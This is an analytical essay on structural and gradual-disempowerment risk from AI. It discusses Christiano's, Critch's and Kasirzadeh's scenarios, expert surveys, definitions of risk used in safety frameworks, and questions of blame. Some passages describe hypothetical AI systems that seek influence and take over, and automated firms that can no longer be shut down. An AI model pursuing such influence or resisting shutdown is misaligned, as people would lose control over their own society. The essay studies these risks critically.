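In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described a slow loss of control. He argued that machine learning would make people better at getting "what we can measure". Software can learn by trial and error to reduce the number of crimes reported to the police, because that number is easy to check. But it could do so by discouraging victims from coming forward rather than by preventing crime. Persuading someone is also easier to measure than helping them find out what is true. As AI takes over more decisions, the figures would improve faster and faster, and the people watching them would find it harder to see what was wrong.

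This differs from Kulveit's account in that the systems pursue a stand-in for what people want. Christiano's post also has a second part, in which training happens to produce systems that seek influence for themselves, much as evolution produces organisms that spread. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman complained that the wording had misled readers into thinking that no robot armies were involved. Christiano agreed that they were an important aspect of the second part. He added that the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker, with perhaps about a year between things going wrong and a takeover. He had stressed that phase because he thought it was the last chance to do something. So only the first part of his story is about losing control without a seizure, and it may be a prelude to one.

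Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same outcome no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times without changing where the group eats. It may even be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one friend away from the restaurant.

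Critch's main story is about a "production web". Companies adopt software that does managers' jobs, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, in materials, construction and robots, until they no longer need anyone outside. People get cheap goods and generous severance pay, so they have trouble proving harm in court. By the time people agree that the companies are working towards something incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended and too closely tied to everyone's basic needs to shut down. Eventually the factories use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

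Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed, and regulators demand better reports. But countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom, and the stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind. The ending is the same each time. This is the counterfactual test applied to a whole economy, since changing what any one bank, regulator or company does only changes who takes the next step. Critch considers Zwetsloot and Dafoe's thinking similar, but says they give little attention to the loops that keep such processes going.

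Three versions of a story with the same ending don't show that the real world would end that way. Some of Critch's readers also asked why companies whose AIs were loyal to their shareholders would go on producing things that harm everyone, since a loyal AI could make just as much money and then spend it as the shareholders wished. Critch answered with an example. At first, a company's board meets its AI chief executive regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, and its rivals have stopped holding them, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without asking. The AI may warn the board that it will serve them less well, but it obeys. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings, but a board that kept them alone would fall behind its rivals. Laboratories racing to build a powerful system face the same problem.

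Whether this is a serious problem depends on how much the meetings cost. Suppose that people run half of an economy's companies, by size, and AI runs the other half. The automated half grows by 10% a year. (The numbers are invented.)

| Yearly growth of companies run by people | Their share of the economy after 50 years |
|---|---|
| 9.9% | 49% |
| 8% | 29% |
| 2% | 2% |

If keeping people in charge reduces annual growth by a tenth of a percentage point, they will still have nearly half the economy in 50 years, but they will have almost none if it reduces growth by eight points. Critch believes the reduction will be large in the early years, when speed matters most. His critics think people's needs are cheap to meet in a rich economy, but neither side had measurements.

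A smaller share also does not necessarily mean poverty. In the middle row, the companies run by people end up about 47 times as large as they began. They would be worse off only if the automated companies used their greater wealth against them, for instance by outbidding them for land and electricity or by paying for more favorable laws. Kulveit's argument therefore needs step five, since growth alone would not disempower anyone.

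### Does society have to collapse?

The economy works extremely well in Kulveit's account and for most of Critch's story. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a society that weakens instead. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. The usual picture is of one sudden event, such as a superintelligent system turning against people, which Kasirzadeh calls "decisive". In her "accumulative" alternative, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would earlier have survived.

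Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, and governments watch everyone. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off the electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people riot, and nobody believes official announcements. Governments that might have cooperated are too busy with problems at home, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

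Much of this is misuse, since criminals take over the refrigerators and terrorists design the pathogens. The structural risk is that each harm makes the others harder to repair. For example, a country could probably get through a long blackout if it had reliable news and working markets, but it might not if it had neither.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has always recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected than any earlier one, and points to COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption now spreads fast, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because the world's economy recovered.

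Small harms add up when they do damage faster than people repair it. If disruptions take ten points a year off a country's resilience and repairs restore eight, the country will be 50 points weaker after 25 years, but it won't weaken if repairs restore all ten, however many disruptions there are. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate either rate. She suggests that regulators in different sectors watch for accumulating damage and share what they find, much as financial regulators do, and that researchers simulate how the harms interact.

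### Would loyal AI advisers help?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it begins, whereas an AI takeover or a coup might not be obvious until it was too late. People could also use powerful AI to respond to gradual disempowerment, provided the AI isn't seriously disloyal. The essay concludes that most work on this problem can wait.

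Shulman told Christiano in 2019 that he thought people would immediately use AI that was fairly well aligned with them, if they had it, to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like software that manipulates people for clicks. He therefore expected the middle ground to be unstable, with people either regaining control fairly soon or losing it almost entirely.

Here is how this might work. The people who run an organisation will want its AI to be honest at least with them. An AI adviser that understood the economy could tell a voter that a proposed law would leave her with no say in ten years, and suggest a better one. If a few companies drifted from their owners' wishes, everyone else's advisers would notice, and voters and courts could deal with those companies.

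This objection is strong against the first half of Christiano's story, where people fail because they can't see what is happening, but weaker against Critch's, where they see it and each carries on. An adviser can tell a board that all companies would be better off if they slowed down, but it would also have to say what happens to a company that slows down alone. Climate scientists have given governments detailed and honest advice for decades, and emissions have come down far more slowly than the advice called for.

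*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, distinguishes disempowerment in a particular situation from a more structural kind. People are disempowered in a particular situation if a chatbot leaves them with a distorted picture of reality or leads them to act against their own values. Asking a chatbot for advice and following it need not do either. But people who see their situation accurately and act on their values can still live in a world that goes against those values. The study describes Kulveit's scenario as more permanent and structural than the individual kind of disempowerment, because it narrows the range of things a person can do to influence society at all. Good advice can correct a person's distorted picture of reality, but it can't give them bargaining power.

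*the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* illustrates this with monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some have human representatives who sincerely speak up for them, while other people in the city care only about their own growth and security. The representatives can see what is happening to the forest but may still be unable to save it. The piece also questions whether cleverer diplomats would always reach a settlement, since they might also be better at making threats they can't take back.

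But people, unlike the monkeys in the city, start with all the power over their society. They own the companies, write the laws and can still switch the machines off. AI advisers might also make agreements easier by working out terms that suit many parties and checking whether everyone keeps to them. Agreement was the hard part of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's proposal for shared rules.

Much therefore depends on when people act. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that once people have built a collective system much more powerful than they are, they will eventually be unable to undo the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world will oppose undoing it. By then, most of that "everyone" would be machines. If he is right, advisers are most useful while people are still needed, which is a reason not to delay the work. If people keep as much influence after losing their jobs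 as pensioners have, there is more time.

### The missing opposition

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these scenarios are unlikely because the people in them don't resist enough. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he examines Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's accounts and finds that their feedback loops all reinforce the danger. He says that both accounts show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although major changes in technology have repeatedly provoked it.

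His earliest examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recent ones include the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 for limits on AI, activists who have gone on hunger strike against AI companies, and people who try to corrupt the data that models learn from. Jedlička expects more resistance because many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, facing a bloc of people it has pushed aside. Outcomes would also differ by country. The European Union may cushion the loss of jobs better than the United States, for example, and China's government can control how companies use AI.

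People might also react before any harm occurs. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's reactions to AI they expect in the future become strong enough to redirect its development. A prediction of disaster could then turn out false because it frightened people into preventing the disaster.

The criticism is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh. She says the zigzag line in her diagram of accumulating harm stands for local recoveries, and her text mentions citizens who resist surveillance. But in her example the government responds with more surveillance, so resistance makes things worse. Jedlička is right that neither account explores cases where resistance works. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but assume that a state with AI-equipped security forces could contain it.

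The historical evidence doesn't clearly support Jedlička's argument. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and factory owners went on to mechanise the textile industry. He also allows that a failed uprising may strengthen the people it aimed to overthrow, and that society could drift towards disempowerment for a long time before unrest breaks out. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would still hold if the drift had gone too far to reverse by then.

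The writers' strike may be the most informative of his examples. The studios made concessions because they could not make their programmes without writers. A strike by people whose work nobody needed would achieve nothing, as the second and third steps of the argument imply. So the two sides may disagree less about whether people will resist than about whether they will do so while resistance still costs somebody money. A revolt may look impossible until shortly before it starts, as in Granovetter's crowd, so a calm public is poor evidence that nobody will object.

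National differences help only if cautious countries can stay cautious. In Critch's third version, they loosen their rules when they see their neighbours getting richer. A large economy such as the European Union can more easily keep its rules strict because companies want to sell there, but that advantage would shrink if companies sold mostly to other automated companies.

### Pay packets and ballot papers

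Each side can cite evidence from late 2026. In the third quarter, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, which is all the income earned from producing goods and services in the country. International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026) that this put 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

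*Gradual Disempowerment* gave labour's share as about 60% in January 2025. That figure and the 49.6% measure different things, so the gap between them is not a ten-point fall in under two years. Estimates near 60% usually count part of what self-employed people earn as pay for work, and some leave certain taxes out of total income. The 49.6% counts only employees' pay and divides it by all domestic income.

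An invented economy with a total income of $100 shows how much this matters. Employees get $50, self-employed people get $10, taxes on sales and property take $7, and the remaining $33 is profit, rent and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. By the narrow measure, labour's share is 50%. If we instead count $8 of the self-employed income as pay for work and leave the taxes out of the total, labour gets $58 out of $93, or 62%, though nobody's income has changed.

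Compared with earlier figures calculated in the same way, 49.6% is still a record low. But employees' share peaked around 1970 and was falling long before people used chatbots, so AI can't explain the whole decline. It may not explain much of the latest part either, because a boom in chips and data centres can raise profits without machines replacing any workers. A smaller share also doesn't have to mean less money. If total income grows by 5% while employees' share falls from 51% to 49.6%, their combined pay still rises by about 2%.

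The figure is also weak evidence about people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues predict that people will lose their say once institutions can do without them, but the 49.6% measures what employers pay workers, not whether they could manage without them. A company might pay less for work it still can't do without, because workers have few other offers. It would be stronger evidence if companies or governments began to ignore strikes that would once have stopped them.

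Meanwhile, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten US states on 3 November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* reported that opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Jedlička says the scenarios leave out this kind of balancing loop, in which more AI requires more data centres, and the new data centres lead local residents to vote for restrictions.

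It may also weaken the second step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The towns had influence because companies wanted their land, power and water. The voters' labour mattered little, since a data centre employs few people once it is built. If AI continues to need sites for data centres, the people who live there may keep some bargaining power after their jobs have gone.

But the votes only show that people have influence while the economy still depends on them, which neither side disputes. Most of the complaints were about a building next door. A voter can object to one and still use AI all day at work, which makes her employer more dependent on AI than the building does. The votes also cover a small number of places, and a restriction in one county may only move construction to another. If so, the loop is too weak to slow AI much, and each town is in the position of a single company in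 Critch's story. The industry would then need only enough places like Harwood, North Dakota, the one town where it won.

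## Is structural risk a separate kind of risk?

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists examples of structural risks that include a gradual loss of human control, growing inequality, and dictatorships that AI makes harder to overthrow. Clarke and Whittlestone think the idea of structural risk was mainly meant as a perspective to take on any risk, rather than as a way to list risks. Taking this perspective means asking how incentives make people more likely to do harm, even if those people are competent and mean well.

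On this view, a risk can have structural causes and also be an accident or misuse. Suppose researchers release a language model because their careers depend on publishing, and someone else uses it to flood the internet with lies. That is misuse, but the pressure to publish helped cause it. Clarke and Whittlestone conclude that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the risk from AI is structural, or how much priority "structural risk" should get. They would ask instead how important structural causes are to a particular risk, and how much a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

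### Why the shares don't add up

A simple calculation supports them. Suppose thieves can steal a dangerous AI model only in a year when a skilled gang is trying, an engineer has left a security hole, and a manager worried about a rival has cancelled the check that would have found it. If each has an independent 50% chance (the numbers are invented), the yearly risk of theft is 12.5%.

The risk falls to zero if the police arrest the gang, the engineer closes the hole, or the manager keeps the check. Malice, incompetence and incentives therefore each account for 100% of the risk, and any way of dividing it into shares that add up to 100% would be arbitrary. But the effect of each measure is clear. Halving the chance of any one of the three cuts the risk to 6.25%, so someone with a limited budget should start with whichever is cheapest to halve.

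In a later comment under the post, Clarke put the point more simply. When something goes wrong, the cause can be malice, incompetence or incentives, and is often a mixture of all three. One could call a risk misuse if it is mostly due to malice, an accident if mostly due to incompetence, and structural if mostly due to incentives. Clarke had come to think that these labels only cause confusion, because it is unclear what "mostly" means.

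### The case for a category

Some harms arise without malice or incompetence. Clarke and Whittlestone themselves cite monopolies and a less stable nuclear balance as examples, and such harm has been measured at the German petrol stations. An official whose form lists only accidents and misuse might leave all of these out, so a third category for structural risk would be a useful reminder.

Structural risk could be defined as a separate category in at least two ways. The category could include every risk in which structural causes are especially important. Clarke and Whittlestone allow this in a footnote, provided that writers make clear what they are doing and accept that the boundary is vague. Or it could include only harms that involve no malice or incompetence. That boundary is sharper, but it excludes the Uber crash and much of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about how competition shapes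 AI.

People use "structural risk" to mean both a kind of risk and a way of looking at risk. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks as categories that organisations have to manage. Pilditch calls overreliance on AI advice "a current structural risk" and also recommends "a structural risk perspective". Using both meanings is fine as long as nobody tries to add up the shares of risk due to accidents, misuse and structure.

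*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks collected from earlier frameworks, shows how a classification can leave out structural causes. One of its two schemes records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether this was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system's release. A race between companies fits this scheme poorly because no single human or system causes it. The other scheme sorts risks by subject and has separate entries for competition and the concentration of power.

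### One blackout, five answers

Official and company definitions of structural risk differ more than their similar names suggest. Google DeepMind's researchers use two definitions in the same paper. Near the start, they describe structural risks as harms that arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. This is close to the counterfactual test. Later they use the definition already mentioned, which covers only unintended harms whose causes develop slowly.

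The condition about time separates structural risks from what the paper calls mistakes, in which an AI system causes harm through a short series of outputs without knowing that it will. The paper's other two areas are misuse and misalignment. It groups risks by the kind of remedy that might work, but notes that this is "not a categorization", since many real cases are mixtures.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "systemic risks", by which they mean risks that result from the widespread use of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. They discuss two, the effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. They note in a footnote that the European Union's AI Act uses the same term differently, for general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". The Code of Practice, which helps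 companies comply with the Act, singles out four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Most analysts would classify most of these as misuse or accidents.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticise the Act for sometimes tracing systemic risk only to particular capabilities of the most advanced models. They say this overlooks harm from interactions between AI systems. They would distinguish between risks from a single model, several models together, a model built into an online platform, and a model built into an institution.

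Another scheme, for catastrophic risks, lists four sources: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks such as a poor safety culture, and rogue AIs. It treats competition as a separate, "environmental" cause. But its examples of this cause mostly show a race making the other three worse, for instance when a company saves money on security and a criminal obtains its model.

A fast-moving example shows how much these definitions differ. In the imaginary electricity grid from earlier, software in 50,000 homes overreacts to every shortage and surplus. If that software runs on general-purpose AI models and responds once a minute, a shortage of 10 megawatts turns into a surplus of 76 megawatts within five minutes, and a town loses power.

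| Definition | Does the blackout count as structural or systemic? |
|---|---|
| Harm that no single change would have prevented | Depends on how many companies supply the software |
| Unintended harm whose causes develop slowly | Not if the cause is five minutes of swings; yes if it is the years in which people installed the software |
| Harm from widespread use of general-purpose AI | Yes |
| Large-scale harm from a general-purpose model, as in the EU | Probably not, since no model needed a dangerous capability |
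| Malicious use, an AI race, organisational failure or a rogue AI | None fits well |

The swings grow only if more than 40,000 homes respond. If one company supplies all 50,000, it can prevent the blackout by changing its software, so by the first answer the harm isn't structural. If ten companies supply 5,000 homes each and one switches its software off, 45,000 homes still respond and the swings still grow, though more slowly. A single supplier could stop the swings from growing only if there were five or fewer suppliers of equal size. So whether this blackout counts as structural may depend on how concentrated the market is, even though every home behaves in the same way.

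The choice of label affects how people respond. A company that treats the blackout as a mistake will test its own product more carefully, but with only 5,000 homes the test will go well. Google DeepMind's paper would not cover the blackout under either label, because it leaves both mistakes and structural risks out of scope.

### What do evaluators look at?

If AI evaluators also look mainly at single systems, they could easily miss a harm like that blackout. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) divided evaluation into three layers. For misinformation, a capability test measures how often a model produces falsehoods. A human interaction study measures whether people believe them, which may depend on whether the app labels AI-written text. A systemic impact study examines whether the falsehoods damage trust in shared news sources,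 which also depends on whether a society has institutions that people rely on to check facts. After surveying the evaluations that existed in 2023, they called capability tests the main approach.

More recently, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released their models, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored each from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result) on seven subjects, such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison is a little unfair to the developers, because the researchers found many of the outside studies by searching for those subjects.

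Developers' average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The first figure covers only four models, but the researchers also found declines when they compared successive models from the same company. Scores for bias were more erratic, rising from 0.32 in one quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the next. One developer said in an interview that the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies that did not want to look bad reported nothing.

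Even this survey doesn't directly measure how much attention structural effects get. Reuel and colleagues studied properties that a developer can often measure before release. They deliberately left out effects on society as a whole, such as changes in trust, inequality and the concentration of authority, because these depend on how people use a model. Their results are evidence that developers neglect some social questions they can answer, but don't show how much anyone does about the questions developers can't answer alone.

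The safety policy of NAVER, a South Korean internet company, says that the harms people worry about broadly fall into two categories, loss of control and misuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the policy for not citing research on which risks to include, since it could miss some that experts have identified.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, leave out structural risks more deliberately. They want independent auditors to inspect the leading AI companies for misuse, unintended behaviour of AI systems, poor information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to chatbots. These risks can all be linked directly to what a company did or failed to do. They describe structural risks as "not a design target", and give as examples people losing analytical skills, the transformation of the economy, and a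 society that copes less well with power cuts because so much of it runs on AI. They say they do not oppose audits of such risks.

Brundage and colleagues checked their list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. They found that their four categories covered every case except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. But this check would find few structural harms even if there were many, because people usually report an incident when something goes wrong on a particular day. They are unlikely to file a report because cover letters have gradually stopped being informative or petrol has become a few cents more expensive.

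Researchers do study structural risks, mostly without using the term. Economists measured what happened to the cover letters and the petrol prices, and political scientists have argued for years about missile launchers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares research on AI ethics with research on AI safety, lists the "epistemic erosion of communities" among the risks in the ethics papers. Structural risks are missing mainly from the documents that companies and their auditors use to decide whether a model is safe to release.

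### What 272 experts thought

Experts on AI risk do not seem to regard structural risks as minor. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of them in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

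They answered once on the assumption that governments and organisations would carry on as they were, and once on the assumption that they would take practical, affordable precautions. These are the average chances of catastrophe for four of the five risks that they rated most severe:

| Risk | Carrying on as now | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
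| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The fifth was false information, at 12.8% without new precautions.

Two of the four risks in the table, competition and concentration of power, are structural on almost any definition, but the experts expected precautions to affect them differently. With precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition fell by more than half, the largest proportional drop in the table, while the chance from concentration of power fell by about two-fifths. The estimates for inequality and unemployment, and for environmental harm, also stayed above 10% with precautions. If the experts are right, how hard a risk is to reduce depends on more than whether it is structural.

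These figures are rough. The experts rated only the subjects they knew, so as few as 34 people rated some risks, and specialists may overrate the dangers they study. The 95% confidence interval for competition (12.0% to 21.6%) overlaps with those of the other three. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the precautions, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

The threshold for a catastrophe also makes economic risks look worse. A hundred billion dollars is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. Workers could easily lose that much to AI over five years without most people calling it a catastrophe, whereas a million deaths would be one by any standard. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of harm at each level may not be equally bad.

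One also cannot add the percentages together. The study describes the danger of competition as the release of unsafe and error-prone systems, so a catastrophe caused by competition might also be caused by dangerous capabilities or a cyberattack. Saeri and colleagues caution that the outcomes are probably correlated and that they did not estimate the chance of at least one occurring. Clarke and Whittlestone's objection to shares applies here too. The answers help show which risks the experts think precautions would reduce, but not how much of the total danger is structural.

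### Should a company's safety plan cover structural risks?

The structural argument itself provides a good defence of leaving structural risks out. If changing one agent's behaviour would hardly affect a risk, it seems odd to ask that agent to prevent it. Google DeepMind's researchers say that structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create alone, and that each risk may need its own approach. People may also disagree about what would count as a solution, which is a political question that engineers have no special right to settle.

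Cover letters are an example. Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI could have tested how well it wrote them, but no test of the model would have revealed how many applicants would use it or how employers would react. If OpenAI had then made ChatGPT refuse to write them, applicants could soon have switched to another company's model. A promise to protect the value of cover letters would have been empty, and an auditor could not have checked whether the company had kept it. Brundage and colleagues avoid such promises by limiting audits to harms that can be linked to a company's conduct.

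The defence is weaker where a company can do some of the work. A developer could test its pricing agent in a market with other companies' agents, as Lee did, and a company that supplies most of the homes on a grid could calculate what happens when they all respond together. Weidinger and colleagues say that the interactions they describe are complex but often within developers' control. Developers also have information that outsiders need, such as how much energy their models use, and they can evidently report more of it, since they reported more in 2022 than in 2025.

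The exclusion is also narrower than it sounds. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how a company makes decisions about safety, and they worry about managers who press safety teams to approve a model in time for a deadline. This pressure is an example of structure affecting AI, one of the two directions of influence that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe. Auditors doing this work would have had a good chance of noticing that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division. Their audit would mostly leave out the other direction, AI's effect on everyone outside the company.

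Someone else then has to study those effects. Google DeepMind's researchers leave them to future work, though they point out that better methods of controlling what models do would also make the models easier for governments to regulate. For nearly all the risks, the experts in the Delphi study assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and standards bodies, together with the developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues add that safeguards built into a model can't resolve problems caused by the structure of markets, and that these problems belong to areas such as competition policy and labour protection.

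Without outside pressure, developers may not do even the part they could do themselves. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies often evaluate social impact only if the evaluations help sell the product or affect business figures, "or if regulation forces us".

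## Who is responsible when no one person caused the harm?

A company that releases a model without proper testing can blame its rivals, who would have pulled ahead if it had waited. Its engineers can blame their managers, and the managers can blame the investors. If the incentives are the real cause, perhaps nobody is at fault. This excuse seems to follow from the structural argument that a change in one agent's behaviour often makes little difference, since people don't expect to be blamed for what they could not have prevented.

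### Which word lets people off?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argues that calling an AI disaster an "accident" excuses the people responsible. He thinks the people who built the AI should have known better, and some of them almost certainly did. "Misuse" does not describe their behavior either, since almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people are somewhat selfish, and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Krueger considers most existential risk (x-risk) from AI to be structural, like climate change.

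Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the words have the opposite connotations for him, at least when a company has released a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. "Structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but worried that if people stopped talking about structure, they would think developers only needed to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives to be less careful.

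Steven Byrnes, a reader, pointed out that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Another reader proposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness". Rob Bensinger objected that a researcher who hears about "recklessness risk" may notice that he doesn't feel reckless at work and conclude that he is not responsible.

Krueger and Shah disagree mainly about what listeners will infer, and different listeners probably infer different things. Neither word has to imply a judgment about blame. Someone who calls a risk structural is making a claim about what would reduce it. That claim can be true of a disaster even if a developer is also to blame, in the sense that the developer ought to have acted differently.

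### Five degrees of fault

Lawyers have a finer scale than "accident" and "misuse". A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists five degrees of fault, which differ mostly in what the person knew. Here is how they might apply to a manager at Uber who sent out test cars with one operator instead of two:

| Degree of fault | What the person knew | The manager at Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | Wanted a pedestrian to die |
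| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would follow as a side effect | Was sure that someone would die |
| Recklessness | Knew that it might follow | Knew that operators looked at their phones, and left them alone in the car anyway |
| Negligence | Should have known that it might | Never checked what the operators were doing |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | Checked properly and found nothing wrong |

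Nobody has suggested intent of either kind. It is hard to call this an accident, because Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Whether the manager was reckless or only negligent depends on whether he knew about those violations. The people who knew may not have been the ones who decided how many operators to use, so a company can have all the knowledge that recklessness requires even if no one person in it does.

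Knowing about a risk is also not enough to make someone reckless, since every driver knows they might kill somebody. Courts ask whether taking the risk was unreasonable, and people tend to judge that by what others in the same business are doing. If every company tests its cars with one operator, one operator starts to look reasonable. Competition can therefore lower the standard by which people judge the competitors.

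Courts can find a practice negligent even when it is common in an industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although most tugs had none. The judge, Learned Hand, thought that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution.

Prosecutors charged Uber's operator with negligent homicide. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes her as a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame when a whole system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. Such a job breeds complacency, which is a good reason to look beyond the operator, but it doesn't excuse her much, since she could have put her phone away.

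### Sandy looks for a flat

People at several levels were to blame in the Uber case, but the political philosopher Iris Marion Young was interested in harms that may be no one's fault. *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) tells the story of Sandy, an invented single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall.

A developer buys the run-down building where Sandy lives and plans to turn it into condominiums. She looks for a flat nearer her job, because she spends more than three hours a day on the bus. An agent goes out of his way to help her, but the flats there are too expensive, and the waiting list for a housing subsidy is about two years long. She spends her savings on a car so that she can live further out, and finds a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work. Then she learns that the landlord, like most others, wants a deposit of three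 months' rent. She no longer has the money, and she may soon be homeless.

Nobody in the story has broken a rule or treated Sandy badly. Her situation isn't sheer bad luck either, because a city that runs its housing this way will predictably have too few decent cheap homes. Young concludes that Sandy suffers an injustice caused by the ordinary actions of buyers, lenders, developers, planners and many others. She does not blame them for the shortage, because nobody can work out which part each of them caused. But she thinks people who commit specific wrongs deserve blame and punishment, such as a bank that refuses to lend in certain neighbourhoods or a landlord who lets a building decay.

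Young calls the usual kind of responsibility "liability". To establish it, people look back for who caused a harm, and they usually clear everyone else. They also treat the harm as a departure from a normal and acceptable state of affairs. Liability doesn't work in Sandy's case, because the normal state of affairs harmed her.

Young therefore adds a second kind, "political responsibility". Everyone who takes part in a process with unjust results has to join with others to change it. They can largely choose how, but those who have more power, or benefit more from the present arrangements, have more responsibility. Sandy shares this responsibility, because people in her position have the most at stake and know best how a proposed remedy would affect them.

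Young also had a practical reason for leaving out blame. People who feel accused look for excuses or for someone else to accuse, and change often requires their cooperation.

### What if they do nothing?

Suppose an AI company takes part in a race that makes every developer less careful. On Young's account, the company is not to blame for the race, but it has a responsibility to help end it. Suppose also that ten years later, the company has done nothing to help end it.

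Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's posthumous book, thinks an agent who ought to shoulder a burden and doesn't is guilty of something. Smyth (2021) quotes her reasoning in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*: "if A doesn't shoulder the burden A has done something wrong".

Young accepted that people "can and should be criticized" for doing too little, but she did not want to call this blame. Smyth defends her against the charge of contradiction by arguing that her kind of responsibility could work like the word "tomorrow", which never refers to a day that has passed. But he doubts that people could use such a concept, because criticism feels just like blame to the person who receives it. Decent homeowners who hear about Sandy will feel guilty even if the speaker insists that they are not at fault.

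Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, are more worried about incentives. If past failures are always forgiven, they argue, people have little reason to act now. They also think the burden would fall unfairly. A country that had wasted its money on its army could tell a thriftier one to pay more towards better working conditions, because the thriftier country could now afford it.

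Nussbaum seems to be right, and Young's view can still hold with this correction. A company can be to blame for refusing, year after year, to help end a race, even if it is not to blame for the race itself. How much blame it deserves would depend on what it could have done and what it would have had to give up, as with any other duty.

Barry and Ferracioli also doubt that Sandy's story has no wrongdoers. Politicians decided how much to spend on social housing and whether investors could leave homes empty, and voters supported them. They think Young overlooks such people partly because she relies on the counterfactual test to decide who is liable, and that test is too strict. Suppose Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the fires merge. The house would have burned down even if only one of them had lit a fire, but the law holds both liable.

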